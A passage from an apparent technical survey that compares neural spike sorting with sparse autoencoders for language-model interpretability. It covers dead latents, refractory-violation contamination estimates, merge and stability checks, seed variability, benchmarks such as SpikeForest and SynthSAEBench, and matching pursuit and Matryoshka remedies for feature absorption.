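Resampling reinitializes dead latents. For each dead latent, *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) picks a random activation, computes the SAE's reconstruction error on it, and points the latent's encoder and decoder along that error.

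An auxiliary loss works throughout training instead. As *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) explains, it asks the dead latents to reconstruct the error $e$ that the live ones leave:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}} = \lVert e - \hat{e}\rVert_2^2$$

Here $\hat{e}$ is the reconstruction from the highest-scoring dead latents. Both methods resemble Kilosort2's search for new templates in the residual and carry a similar risk, because the error may contain noise as well as missed features.

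Some evidence suggests that revived latents do more than fit noise. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) modified several training recipes, adding resampling to two of them, and recovered known features substantially better. But the modifications also changed the learning rate and sparsity, so resampling may not explain all of the improvement.

The standard auxiliary loss applies a ReLU to the dead latents, so those with negative inputs still receive no training signal. *Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (2026) fixes this with a leaky ReLU, which passes a small fraction of each negative value. Simon and colleagues instead start with the average activation subtracted, which reduced the initial share of dead latents on AlphaFold3 from 98% to under 5%.

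Dead latents were once a major problem in SAEs trained on language models. In 2024, *Scaling Monosemanticity* reported that about 65% of the latents in its largest SAE were dead. Recent figures are much lower. In *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), an SAE with 9,216 latents trained on Gemini text embeddings had 29.4% dead latents without an auxiliary loss and 0.4% with one. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) also used an auxiliary loss and found at most 3 dead latents out of 16,384 at any recorded checkpoint.

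The number of latents counted as dead depends on how much data researchers check. A latent that fires on one token in a million has a 37% chance of never firing in a sample of a million tokens, but almost no chance of never firing in ten million. A latent for a rare feature can therefore look dead in a short test.

A truly dead latent resembles an unused template more than a sorting error. Kilosort4 begins its search for spikes with 46,080 simple templates on a Neuropixels probe, and a template that matches nothing adds no false spikes to the output. A dead latent likewise gives no false information about which features were present, but it wastes capacity, which can leave features without a latent or force the live latents to combine them. On ESM3, another protein model, Simon and colleagues' SAE with 2,048 latents captured 100 known biological concepts after they subtracted the average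 activation. Without that step, an SAE four times as large captured 73.

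## Checks that need no known answer

In an ordinary experiment, nobody knows which neuron fired which spike, so neuroscientists look for signs of error in the sorter's output. They check whether a single cell could have fired all the spikes in a unit, and whether the same units appear when they rerun the sorter or try a different one. SAE researchers can also retrain an SAE and compare the results, but they know of no fact about features that would rule out a latent.

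### Spikes that are too close together

If two spikes in a unit are closer together than a neuron's refractory period, they can't both have come from the same neuron. Neuroscientists call such a pair a refractory violation.

Most stray spikes cause no violation, because they fall in the long gaps between the neuron's own spikes. Vincent and Economo, in *Assessing cross-contamination in spike-sorted electrophysiology data* (2024), worked out how to estimate the total contamination from the few that do. Suppose a unit contains spikes from two neurons that fire independently and at steady rates. Let $F$ be the share of spikes from the neuron that contributes fewer, $r$ the unit's total firing rate and $\tau$ the refractory period. A violation occurs when a spike from one neuron falls within $\tau$ on either side of a spike from the other, so the number of violations per spike in the unit is

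$$v = 2\tau r F(1-F)$$

Solving for $F$ gives

$$F = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \sqrt{1 - \frac{2v}{\tau r}}\right)$$

$F$ is the false discovery rate, which is one minus the unit's precision.

For example, a unit that fires 8 times a second for ten minutes has 4,800 spikes. If 24 of them are violations, $v$ is only 0.5%, but with a refractory period of 2.5 milliseconds, $F$ is about 15%, so roughly 700 spikes came from the wrong neuron.

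The same violation rate implies more contamination at lower firing rates. At 20 spikes a second, a rate of 0.5% corresponds to 5% contamination. At 4 spikes a second, it corresponds to 50%, the most possible with two neurons. Yet researchers often accept or reject units using one fixed cutoff, typically between 0.1% and 1%. *Alpha-synuclein overexpression reduces neural activity within a basal ganglia vocal nucleus* (2026) removed units if more than 5% of the intervals between spikes were under 1.5 milliseconds. According to the formula, an even mixture of two neurons would fail this test only if the mixture fired more than about 67 times a second. The researchers in that study also inspected each unit's intervals by eye.

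The formula also assumes that the neurons fire independently. They produce more violations if they tend to be active at the same times, and fewer if they don't. In Vincent and Economo's simulations of units firing twice a second, the same violation rate could mean contamination of 13% or 36%, depending on how the neurons' activity overlapped. The middle unit in the earlier drift example is an extreme case. It contains one neuron's spikes from after the slip and its neighbour's from before, so it would show almost no violations even though 40% of its spikes come from the second neuron.

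Some sorters also discard any spike that comes within a fraction of a millisecond of another. This removes violations but leaves most of the contamination. The analyst has to subtract the discarded period from $\tau$, or the contamination estimate will be too low.

Vincent and Economo's full model allows for changing firing rates and several contaminating neurons, but its estimates for single units are noisy because violations are rare. In simulated ten-minute recordings, the typical error was 13 percentage points. An accurate estimate for a unit that fires once or twice a second would require hundreds of minutes of recording. Across 1,000 units, the errors largely cancelled, and the model estimated median contamination to within about 3 percentage points.

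They therefore used it to survey 12 public datasets, all from mice. The predicted median false discovery rate ranged from 3.1% to 50.0% across the datasets. The means were usually higher than the medians because a minority of units were badly contaminated. In the largest dataset (33,997 units), the median was 4.0% and the mean was 25.1%. These results show that published units can contain many spikes from other cells, but they can't be used to rank laboratories or sorters, since some researchers may have removed poor units before sharing their data.

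### When to join two units

The refractory period can also help find splits. If two units are pieces of one neuron, a spike in one should almost never come within a millisecond or two of a spike in the other, so the pair's cross-correlogram will have a dip at zero lag.

*A spike sorting toolbox for up to thousands of electrodes* (Yger, Spampinato and colleagues, 2018) describes an automatic merging rule for the sorter SpyKING CIRCUS. The sorter joins two units if their templates have a similarity above 0.8, where 1 means the same shape, and if their spikes coincide far less often than those of independent neurons would.

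The rule works best for units that fire often. Suppose two units each fire 5 times a second for ten minutes, and the program counts coincidences in bins of 2 milliseconds. Independent neurons would coincide about 30 times, so finding no coincidences is strong evidence of a split. If each unit fires only once every two seconds, the expected number is 0.3, so finding none is almost no evidence either way.

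Yger and colleagues tested the rule on retinal recordings in which a second electrode registered one cell's spikes. The error rate for that cell was close to the lowest they could reach by using the true spike times to decide which units to join. They add that an experimenter who uses cross-correlograms to join units cannot also use them to validate the result.

A dip can also be misleading. Pillow and colleagues found that when a sorter misses the overlapping spikes of different neurons, it leaves a dip in their cross-correlograms. If two such neurons also have similar templates, the rule could join them by mistake. Some experimenters look for a peak instead. The alpha-synuclein study treated a strong peak at zero lag as a reason to join two units. Such a peak can mean that the sorter has recorded the same spikes under two templates, whereas a dip suggests that it has divided one neuron's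 spikes between them. But two neurons that fire together would also produce a peak.

SLAy, a newer program described in *SLAy-ing oversplitting errors in high-density electrophysiology spike sorting* (Koukuntla, DeWeese and colleagues, 2026), replaces both of Yger and colleagues' measures. It compares waveforms using a neural network that accounts for where on the probe each part of the waveform appears. It also calculates the earth mover's distance between the cross-correlogram and the one expected by chance. This distance is the least work needed to reshape one histogram into the other, as if they were piles of earth, so it uses the whole histogram and not only the central bin. SLAy sets its own thresholds for each dataset.

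Koukuntla and colleagues first split units artificially, so they knew which pieces belonged together. SLAy found most of these pairs without joining unrelated units and did much better than an existing program. On the original recordings, it made about 95% of the joins that human curators had made, and curators accepted about 90% of its suggestions. The 2025 version of the paper reported agreement of about 85%.

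Agreement with curators is weaker evidence than agreement with a second electrode, because curators judge units by much the same waveforms and cross-correlograms. Curators also disagree with each other. In *SpikeInterface, a unified framework for spike sorting*, two experts who curated the same Kilosort2 output agreed on only 226 of 351 units. No rule for merging clusters can cleanly recover the missed spikes that Saccomano and colleagues found in low-precision clusters, because those clusters also contain other neurons' spikes.

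### Running the sorter again

A different kind of check asks whether a unit survives a repeat of the analysis. Barnett, Magland and Greengard (2015), in *Validation of neural spike sorting algorithms without ground-truth information*, match the units from two runs and calculate the stability of each one:

$$s = \frac{2m}{n + n'}$$

Here $n$ and $n'$ are the unit's spike counts in the two runs, and $m$ is the number of spikes that appear in both. This is the F1 score with the other run in place of the ground truth.

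One test of this check reran a standard clustering method on 6,901 spikes from a rat's motor cortex. The method starts from random positions and keeps the best of several attempts. With ten attempts per run, four of the eight units were less stable than the rest. With 100 attempts, every unit had a stability close to 1, because the method found nearly the same solution in every run. Rerunning it therefore revealed nothing, even though the units had not become more accurate.

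An experimenter has to change the data to learn anything from a consistent sorter. Barnett and colleagues clustered two separate thirds of the spikes and used each result to label the remaining third. They tested this on three well-separated clusters but set the program to find four, which forced it to cut the largest cluster in half. The F1 score for that cluster was about 0.70, but the two halves had a stability of about 87%. The cluster was longer in one direction, so the program cut it across the middle every time, and the stability of these incorrect halves rose to 98.5% with 100 times as much data.

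Adding noise worked better. Barnett and colleagues took each spike's deviation from its unit's average and added it to another spike in the same unit. The spikes of a properly isolated unit spread out a little but keep their label, whereas many spikes change label when a boundary runs through the middle of a dense cluster. The stability of the two halves fell to about 75%, close to the true F1 score, and stayed there in the larger dataset.

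They also tested a sorter on a full recording from a monkey's retina, this time flipping the sign of the noise. Of the ten units, the five with the largest waveforms were stable. The same five had clear refractory gaps, which supports the stability result because the refractory test does not depend on how the sorter behaves when the data change.

Merged units can still pass a stability check. When Barnett and colleagues set the program to find only four units in the motor cortex data, all four were very stable, although the data clearly contained more than four kinds of waveform. They conclude that stability is "necessary but not sufficient for accuracy."

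*Consensus-Based Sorting of Neuronal Spike Waveforms* (2016) uses repeated runs to define the units. This may produce better units, but their stability across those runs is then no longer a separate check. Similarly, if cross-correlograms were used to help decide which units to merge, they cannot validate the merged units.

### Agreement between sorters

Different programs are more likely to make different mistakes. For the SpikeInterface study, Buccino and colleagues ran six sorters on one 15-minute Neuropixels recording from a mouse. The sorters reported between 187 and 628 units each, for a total of 2,031. The study counted two units as the same if their agreement score was at least 0.5. By that measure, all six sorters agreed on only 33 units, and two or more agreed on 263.

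Comparing 33 with 2,031 makes the disagreement look somewhat worse than it was. The total counts every sorter's version of a shared unit separately, so the 33 account for 198 of the 2,031. One sorter reported only 187 units, so all six could have agreed on at most 187, and 33 is still low compared with that maximum.

To find out which units to trust, Buccino and colleagues repeated the comparison on a simulated recording of 250 neurons. All six sorters agreed on 139 units. Almost all of the false positive units were found by only one sorter, while most of the real ones were found by at least two. Kilosort2 reported 147 false positives, only 4 of which matched a unit from another sorter. Keeping only the units that Kilosort2 shared with IronClust would have removed 96% of Kilosort2's false positives and kept 95% of its correct units. Other pairs of sorters worked less well, and some would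 have discarded many real neurons that only one sorter in the pair had found.

Agreement is therefore useful for removing false units, but it is less useful for detecting merges and splits, because sorters share many steps and assumptions. If two neighbouring neurons have nearly identical waveforms, any program that relies on waveforms is likely to merge them, and several may report the same mixed unit. This probably happened in Pedreira and colleagues' crowded recordings, where two different programs found similarly few neurons. Harris and colleagues saw both a person and a program split the same bursting cell. The neurons in Buccino and colleagues' simulation fired independently at random times, without the synchrony and bursting that can lead several sorters to the same mistake. Real recordings may therefore contain more shared errors than the simulation suggests.

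### SAEs trained from different starting points

The nearest SAE equivalent of a rerun is to train again from a different random seed, the number that sets the starting weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs with about 32,000 latents each on the same layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model, using the same data in the same order.

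They used the Hungarian method to pair the latents, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7. Only 42% of the latents were shared, and only 30% were for SAEs with about 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B. The share of latents without a counterpart fell slowly as they trained more SAEs. With nine seeds on Pythia, about 35% of an SAE's latents still had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

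The overlap fell when the SAEs had more latents or allowed more to fire at once, and rose with longer training. It was higher for SAEs with the classic sparsity penalty than for TopK SAEs. Earlier studies found that SAEs trained on GPT-2 shared over 90% of their latents, but those SAEs were smaller and used the classic penalty.

In the simulated spike recording, a unit that only one sorter found was probably false, but latents that only one SAE found are harder to dismiss. One such latent fired on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its written description predicted its firing well. The latent paired with it in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10. Paulo and Belrose take such cases as a sign that a single SAE misses many interpretable features. But a good description is limited evidence, because Korznikov and colleagues obtained nearly normal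 interpretability scores from SAEs with partly random weights.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, suggest another explanation. They estimated how likely each latent was to reappear in a newly trained SAE. Reconstructing activations and preserving the model's predictions depended mostly on the stable latents. The unstable ones had little effect individually and often responded to rare details of spelling or formatting. But as a group, the unstable latents from different seeds covered the same few dimensions.

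For instance, suppose that some activations lie in a plane and point in every direction within it equally often. SAEs trained from different seeds will all recover the plane, but they may place their latents at different angles, because no angle is better than another. Barnett and colleagues describe the same effect in clustering. A program that wrongly cuts a round cluster in two will cut it in a different place each time, but it will tend to cut a long cluster the same way.

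As with the long cluster, agreement between seeds does not prove that latents are correct. In the four-feature experiment on absorption, the absorbed solution had a lower training loss than the correct one. SAEs trained from many seeds would therefore tend to reach it, and their latents would match closely while sharing the same gap. Comparing different types of SAE is a better test, much as comparing different sorters is better than running one of them twice. But most SAEs share the preference for sparsity that causes absorption.

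### Tracing a split from one SAE to another

Another weakness of one-to-one matching is that it doesn't identify splits. If one SAE has a single latent where another has two, at least one of the two is left without a correct match, and the comparison shows only a disagreement.

Suvorikova and colleagues use optimal transport, a mathematical method for moving material from one set of places to another at the lowest cost. The material here is activation energy, meaning the average of a latent's squared firing strength. Each SAE's energy adds up to 1, and the method moves all of it from the latents of one SAE to the latents of the other. A latent can send its energy to several destinations. The cost of moving a unit of energy from latent $j$ to latent $k$ is $2(1-\rho_{jk})$, where

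$$\rho_{jk} = \frac{C_{jk}}{\sqrt{E_j E_k}}$$

is their activation similarity. $E_j$ and $E_k$ are the averages of the two latents' squared firing strengths, and $C_{jk}$ is the average product of their firing strengths on the same token. The similarity is 1 if the two latents always fire in proportion and 0 if they never fire together.

Suppose a latent in one SAE is split cleanly in another, so that on every token exactly one of the parts fires, with the same strength as the original. If a part carries a share $q$ of the original's energy $E$, then the average product of their firing strengths is $qE$, because the part matches the original wherever it fires. The denominator is $\sqrt{E \cdot qE}$, so

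$$\rho = \sqrt{q}$$

Parts with 70% and 30% of the energy therefore have similarities of 0.84 and 0.55 with the whole. If the firing strength is constant, this is the same as the earlier case of a neuron whose spikes were split into units of 700 and 300, with agreement scores of 0.7 and 0.3. With a cutoff of 0.7 on activation similarity, a researcher would find the larger part and miss the smaller one. The transport plan sends 70% of the latent's energy to one part and 30% to the other, so both remain visible. The transport cost is about 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 2, so even a perfectly clean split counts as a substantial difference between the SAEs.

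Absorption instead gives one latent in the second SAE two sources. If the second SAE has absorbed 20% of a general latent's energy into a more specific one, the plan sends that 20% to the absorbing latent, which also receives all the energy of the specific latent from the first SAE. This check works only if the first SAE is free of absorption, because two SAEs that have absorbed the same cases match perfectly.

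Real plans are messier than these idealised cases because thousands of latents compete for the same energy. In SAEs trained on a very small model that writes children's stories, Suvorikova and colleagues found two latents that both responded most strongly to "mom", "dad" and "my". Nearly all of the first latent's energy (98.75%) went to the second, but this was only 54.76% of the energy the second received. The second latent seems to cover more than the first, though Suvorikova and colleagues caution that such fractions do not establish that two latents have the same meaning.

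They also measured which latents cause the disagreement between seeds. Across three larger models, each with SAEs of two sizes, the weakest latents together held 10% of the energy but accounted for 28% to 40% of the transport cost. The strongest latents held half the energy and accounted for 16% to 29% of the cost. This fits Gerasimov and colleagues' finding that unstable latents have little effect individually.

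### Why there is no refractory test for latents

Stability and agreement checks have close counterparts in SAE research, but the refractory test does not. The refractory period is a physical property of neurons, independent of spike sorting, so an experimenter can use it to show that a unit is wrong even if every sorter reports that unit. Nobody knows of a similar limit on when a feature can occur. A feature can be present on consecutive tokens, and no pattern of firing proves by itself that a latent contains two features.

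The rule for joining units does not transfer to latents either. Two units with similar templates that never fire within 2 milliseconds of each other are probably one neuron, because two separate busy neurons would sometimes fire that close together by chance. Latents that never fire on the same token may be fragments of one feature, like the uppercase and lowercase latents for "L". But latents for "dog" and "bird" would also rarely fire on the same token, because one word seldom refers to both, so a lack of shared tokens is not evidence of a split.

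Adding a test of similarity would not solve the problem. Suppose a model represents each animal as a shared "animal" direction plus a specific direction of its own, all perpendicular to one another. If the shared part is twice as long as the specific part, the directions for "dog" and "bird" have a cosine similarity of

$$\frac{2 \times 2}{2^2 + 1^2} = 0.8$$

If their shared part were slightly longer, the two latents would meet both of Yger and colleagues' conditions, and the rule would merge "dog" with "bird".

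Absorption can also keep two latents from firing together even though their features occur together. The lack of joint firing then results from the SAE's objective, not from a rule in the model. In spike sorting, a sorter that discards closely spaced spikes creates a smaller version of this problem, because the resulting gap looks like a refractory period. But an analyst who knows the length of the discarded period can correct for it, because the true refractory period is usually longer.

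Facts about language provide some constraints. A word has only one first letter, so a latent that fires on "table" is not a clean detector of words starting with S. But a researcher can use this fact only after deciding what the latent is supposed to detect, whereas the refractory test works on a unit the experimenter knows nothing about.

### Whether interventions could fill the gap

Researchers can change a language model's activations and observe the effect on its output, which gives them evidence that does not come from the SAE's training. For example, the ablation test for absorption showed that the model relied on a direction hidden in the latent for "short".

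An obvious way to compare two latents is to remove each one wherever it fires and check whether the output changes in the same way. Suvorikova and colleagues show why this fails for fragments. If the output responds to small changes in the activation in the same way on every input, the causal similarity of two latents is

$$s = \rho \cdot \cos(J d_1,\, J d_2)$$

where $d_1$ and $d_2$ are their decoder directions, $J$ converts a change in the activation into a change in the output, and $\rho$ is the activation similarity. If the latents never fire together, $\rho$ is zero and so is $s$, even if their directions are identical. The reason is simple: removing a silent latent changes nothing, so on every token at least one of the two effects is zero.

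The swap suggested earlier for "L" is more useful because it compares the two directions on the same token. This tests the formula's cosine without the factor $\rho$. Replacing "dog" with "bird" should make "barked" less likely and "flew" more likely.

This test would separate many exclusive concepts from arbitrary fragments, but less decisively than a refractory violation identifies a merge. If a swap changes nothing, the difference may simply not matter in the text the researcher chose. After "The children fed the", either animal might lead to a similar continuation. If a swap changes the output, the two directions affect the model differently, but they could still be combinations of the same simpler features, such as a letter and its capitalisation. The result may also depend on context, as it did when Lampinen and colleagues pushed activations along the same direction with and without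 an earlier conversation.

Researchers would therefore need to repeat the swap across many kinds of text and decide how large a difference should count. Neuroscientists also have to choose a value for the refractory period, but they can measure it by recording from single cells. Nobody has an equivalent measurement to set the threshold for features.

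## Whether known answers have led to better methods

When researchers know the right answer, they can measure which method comes closest to it and improve the others. Spike-sorting researchers have had a large shared benchmark since 2020, and SAE researchers got a comparable one in 2026. Developers in both fields have used known answers to raise their methods' scores, but it is less clear how much of the improvement carries over to ordinary recordings and real language models.

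### A shared benchmark for spike sorters

Before 2020, most comparisons of spike sorters appeared in papers that introduced a new one, so the choice of tests could favour the new method, even unintentionally. Magland and colleagues built SpikeForest to provide a more neutral comparison (*SpikeForest, reproducible web-facing ground-truth validation of automated neural spike sorters*, 2020). They ran ten sorters, without manual correction, on 650 recordings from eleven laboratories, with about 35,000 ground-truth units, and posted the scores on a public website.

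No sorter was best on all 13 groups of recordings. IronClust, KiloSort2, MountainSort4 and SpyKING CIRCUS were each among the most accurate on at least six of them. MountainSort4 did especially well on recordings with few channels, and IronClust on simulations and recordings with drift. KiloSort2 stayed accurate on some neurons whose spikes were too small for the other sorters. Tridesclous was among the best on recordings from mouse retina and on two sets of simulations, but was much less accurate on most other recordings.

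The ranking also depended on the measure. SpyKING CIRCUS was among the best in ten groups by average accuracy, which covered only neurons whose spikes stood out well from the noise. It ranked much lower by the number of neurons sorted with an accuracy above 0.8, a count that included neurons with small spikes.

Magland and colleagues also used the known answers to test some of the checks that experimenters rely on when they have no known answers. On simulated recordings from four-wire probes, refractory violations helped predict a unit's accuracy for IronClust but not for the other four sorters they examined. For KiloSort2 and MountainSort4, only the unit's firing rate helped predict accuracy. A cutoff that works for one sorter's output may therefore be of little use for another's.

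In mid-2019, Magland and colleagues sent preliminary SpikeForest results to the developers of all ten sorters, and at least four teams used the benchmark to improve their software. Magland and colleagues report that this improved SpyKING CIRCUS over several months, but they don't give its earlier scores or test it on recordings its developers hadn't seen. They consider overfitting unlikely because each sorter had to handle hundreds of varied recordings with the same settings. That makes it hard to tune a sorter to individual recordings, but a sorter could still adapt to something the simulations share, such as unrealistic noise.

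SpikeForest's scoring also did not penalize false units, because it counted only the unit that best matched each true neuron. KiloSort2 produced the most false units in the simulations, and its developers could not have improved its score by removing them.

SpikeForest's rankings are now out of date because, as Buccino, Sridhar and colleagues note in *Efficient and reproducible pipelines for spike sorting large-scale electrophysiology data*, it does not include newer sorters. They built a system that runs different sorters on real recordings with injected spikes, and found that Kilosort4 outperformed Kilosort2.5. They also found that compressing recordings to a seventh of their size had little effect on accuracy. Known answers also guided the design of Lupin, the sorter built from the best-performing method at each step, though its designers tested it only on simulations.

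### What each kind of ground truth leaves out

Paired recordings are the most realistic, but each covers only one cell. SpikeForest's 174 paired recordings supplied fewer than 1% of its ground-truth units. One group contained 15 neurons, only 11 of which had spikes large enough for any sorter to find. If a sorter splits one of those 11 and its accuracy for that neuron falls from 1 to 0.5, its average over the 11 drops by 0.045. Magland and colleagues warn that a single split or merge can change which sorter ranks first. Most paired recordings come from anaesthetised animals or isolated tissue, which probably makes sorters look more accurate than they are in awake animals.

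Simulations provide thousands of neurons, but their variability is limited to what the designers put in. In SpikeForest, most sorters had much lower precision than recall on paired recordings, while on simulations precision was often higher. Magland and colleagues suggest that the simulations did not reproduce the firing patterns and noise of real tissue. A developer who relied on simulations might work on recovering missed spikes when the larger problem in real recordings is spikes from the wrong cell.

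Hybrid recordings combine a real background with injected spikes. *SHYBRID*, a tool for making them, takes the spikes of one unit and moves them to another place on the probe. Someone must first isolate that unit, so the method is likely to favour neurons that are easy to sort.

Drift adds a subtler bias, because the injected spikes have to move with the tissue and the researcher has to estimate that motion. Suppose the tissue moves 20 micrometres, but the researcher estimates 15 and moves the injected spikes by 15. A sorter that uses the same estimate will line up the injected spikes perfectly while leaving the real neurons 5 micrometres out of place. A sorter that correctly estimates 20 will misplace the injected spikes by 5 and may get a lower score. Researchers can avoid this by injecting spikes into recordings with little drift, but then they learn little about how well the sorter handles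 drift.

### A benchmark with 16,384 known features

SAE research had a similar problem. Many papers tested new designs on their own artificial data, sometimes with fewer than ten features. SAEBench, a set of tests on real language models, is more realistic, but its results vary so much between training runs that small improvements are hard to detect. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso created SynthSAEBench, the synthetic dataset described earlier, as a shared alternative.

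Each activation combines about 34 of the 16,384 features on average. Individual features appear in anywhere from 0.05% to 40% of samples. The data include 128 hierarchies containing 10,880 features in total. A feature in a hierarchy can have up to four children, no two of which fire together. Children fire more strongly when their parent does. Weak random correlations link features throughout the dataset.

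With so many features in 768 dimensions, their directions have to overlap. On average, a feature has a cosine similarity of about 0.15 with its closest neighbour. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that a model the size of Gemma 2 2B would have this much overlap if it represented a billion features.

The recommended SAE has only 4,096 latents, fewer than the number of features, because the same is probably true of SAEs for language models. Training one takes 15 to 20 minutes on a single graphics processor. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso compared five types of SAE: standard, Matryoshka, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and matching pursuit. BatchTopK SAEs keep the strongest latents across a whole batch of activations, so some activations can use more latents than others. JumpReLU SAEs give each latent a learned threshold, below which it does not fire. Matching pursuit SAEs, described earlier, choose latents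 by repeated subtraction.

Each type of SAE was trained with an average of 15 to 45 active latents, using five random starting points per setting. Matryoshka SAEs had the best F1 score (0.88) and the highest average similarity between paired directions (0.78), but they reconstructed poorly. Matching pursuit SAEs reconstructed well but did poorly on the other two measures. BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs performed about as well as each other.

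This pattern persisted when the researchers changed the correlations, the feature frequencies and the depth of the hierarchies. The main exception was when they made each feature's strength vary widely. Standard SAEs then matched the directions best, although F1 scores fell for every type of SAE.

The similarity of 0.78 is better than it looks, because even a decoder trained with the correct firing strengths of the true features reached only 0.87. Chanin reports this result, for a decoder with 4,096 latents, in *Letting Claude do autonomous research to improve SAEs*. The similarity stayed below 1 because hedging can change a latent's direction even if the latent fires at the right times.

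SAEs have since come much closer to that limit. Chanin asked Claude Opus 4.6, a language model made by Anthropic, to improve the benchmark scores by repeatedly proposing a change, testing it and writing up the result. F1 rose from 0.88 to 0.95 overnight. With a few suggestions from Chanin, it reached 0.97 within another day, about the same as classifiers trained with the correct labels. The direction score rose to 0.84. Another researcher's Claude agents reached an F1 of 0.989 with a different method, which switches off any active latent whose removal would not noticeably worsen the reconstruction.

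One of Claude's changes, taken from a 2010 paper on dictionary learning, was to have the encoder compute an initial estimate and then refine it, much as the spike-sorting autoencoder described earlier does. In the SAE, more than three rounds of refinement improved the reconstruction but made the latents worse at tracking the true features.

### The same algorithm in both fields

Matching pursuit offers a closer comparison, because spike sorters and SAEs use nearly the same procedure. Let $r_0$ be the activation and $d_i$ the direction of latent $i$, with length 1. At each step, the SAE picks the latent that best matches what remains and subtracts its contribution:

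$$i_t = \arg\max_i\; d_i\cdot r_t, \qquad r_{t+1} = r_t - (d_{i_t}\cdot r_t)\,d_{i_t}$$

After the subtraction, nothing remains in the direction of the chosen latent, so $r_{t+1}\cdot d_{i_t}=0$. The squared error also falls by exactly the square of the match:

$$\lVert r_{t+1}\rVert^2 = \lVert r_t\rVert^2 - (d_{i_t}\cdot r_t)^2$$

Each step therefore reduces the error or leaves it unchanged. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) traces these properties to work by Mallat and Zhang in 1993.

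Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025) used this procedure as the encoder of an SAE in *From Flat to Hierarchical*. The group included Tolooshams and Ba, who had earlier developed the spike-sorting autoencoder. The group expected the method to suit hierarchies in which parent and child features have perpendicular directions. Once the SAE has subtracted the parent, the child's direction remains, much as subtracting one neuron's template can reveal an overlapping spike. According to Cao and colleagues, the method recovered the hierarchy in a small artificial dataset that Matryoshka SAEs could not fully reconstruct.

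The results on language models were less encouraging. In *Training Matching Pursuit SAEs on LLMs*, Chanin (2025) trained matching pursuit SAEs with about 32,000 latents on Gemma 2 2B and compared them with BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs with the same number of active latents. The matching pursuit SAEs gave the best reconstructions, but they had much more absorption and were worst at recognising labelled concepts in a test with over 140 datasets. Chanin trained only a few SAEs and does not call the comparison rigorous. However, Cao and colleagues also found more absorption and splitting with matching pursuit than with TopK on GPT-2 Small.

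Matching pursuit is also slow because each step takes as much computation as an ordinary SAE's whole encoding. The versions that could vary the number of active latents took about 24 hours to train, compared with about two hours for an ordinary SAE.

A small calculation suggests why subtraction does not prevent absorption. Suppose an activation is the sum of a parent feature $p$ and a child feature $c$, perpendicular and each of strength 1. The SAE has one latent along $p$ and another along $(p+c)/\sqrt{2}$, which has absorbed the parent. The activation's match is 1 with the first latent and $\sqrt{2}$ with the second, so the SAE picks the second. Subtracting it leaves nothing, so the parent latent stays silent. An ordinary SAE has to learn special encoder weights to silence the parent latent, but here the subtraction does it automatically. The correct latents, along $p$ and $c$, would need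 two steps, so a limit on the number of steps favors learning the absorbed version.

When the true features overlap, wrong latents can also reduce the error. Given 4,096 random directions in 768 dimensions, the one that best matches a random vector removes about 1.7% of the vector's squared length, compared with about 5% in 256 dimensions. Each later step can fit part of what remains, and training adjusts the latents to do this better than random directions would. This would explain why the matching pursuit SAEs described earlier reconstructed activations better when the features overlapped more.

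A spike sorter usually has fewer chances to make this mistake. Only a limited number of neurons lie close enough to produce large spikes on the same channels, and the sorter stops when nothing exceeds a threshold based on the noise. The fixed-length version of the SAE, however, uses all its steps even when little of the activation remains.

The most important difference may be when the components are learned. A typical spike sorter has its templates before it runs matching pursuit. An SAE that uses matching pursuit learns its directions through that process, so training can change them in any way that reduces the remaining error. Matching pursuit works well in spike sorting when the templates are good, but this doesn't show that it will find good latents in an SAE.

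### Remedies for absorption and splitting

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, address absorption by changing the training loss. If $\hat{a}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents, the loss adds up the errors for several values of $m$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_m \lVert a-\hat{a}_m\rVert_2^2$$

In SynthSAEBench, the groups contain the first 128, 512, 2,048 and 4,096 latents. Suppose the latent for "starts with S" is in the smallest group and the latent for "short" is not. On the word "short", the smallest group can't reconstruct the "short" feature, so its squared error is 1 if each feature has a strength of 1. If the "starts with S" latent also doesn't fire, the error rises to 2. Absorption would therefore increase the smallest group's reconstruction loss, even though the full SAE could still reconstruct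 the activation perfectly. There is no such penalty if both latents are in the smallest group.

The disadvantage is that the smallest group acts like a small SAE, and small SAEs tend to mix features. In the earlier example of hedging, an SAE's single latent tilted by about 13 degrees towards a second feature. Now suppose a Matryoshka SAE has that latent in its inner group and adds a second latent in the full dictionary. The total error is

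$$2p\sin^2\varphi + q(1-\sin 2\varphi)$$

where $\varphi$ is the tilt, and $p$ (0.20) and $q$ (0.05) are again how often the first feature occurs alone and with the second. The error is lowest at about 7 degrees. The outer reconstruction corrects some of the hedging but not all of it. Matryoshka SAEs also take more computation, and *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) warns that different training runs may not produce the same useful latents.

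Tree SAEs, developed by Cao and colleagues, build the hierarchy into the network. Each latent below the top level has a parent and can fire only when the parent does, so a child cannot completely take over from its own parent. A latent elsewhere in the tree could still absorb the parent's feature, and the parent could fire too weakly. Training periodically gives some parents more children by reassigning dead latents to them, choosing the parents based on how much reconstruction error occurs when each is active.

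On GPT-2 Small, Tree SAEs had about as little absorption and splitting as Matryoshka SAEs and reconstructed activations better. Their main drawback is a larger number of dead latents, which Cao and colleagues attribute to the rigid structure.

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C²R*, add a penalty that considers many tokens at once. Let $z_i$ be the list of latent $i$'s firing strengths across a batch, and let $j(i)$ be the latent whose decoder direction is most similar to its own. With $L$ latents, the penalty is

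$$\frac{1}{L}\sum_i \rho_i^2\left(\lVert z_i\rVert_2+\lVert z_{j(i)}\rVert_2\right)$$

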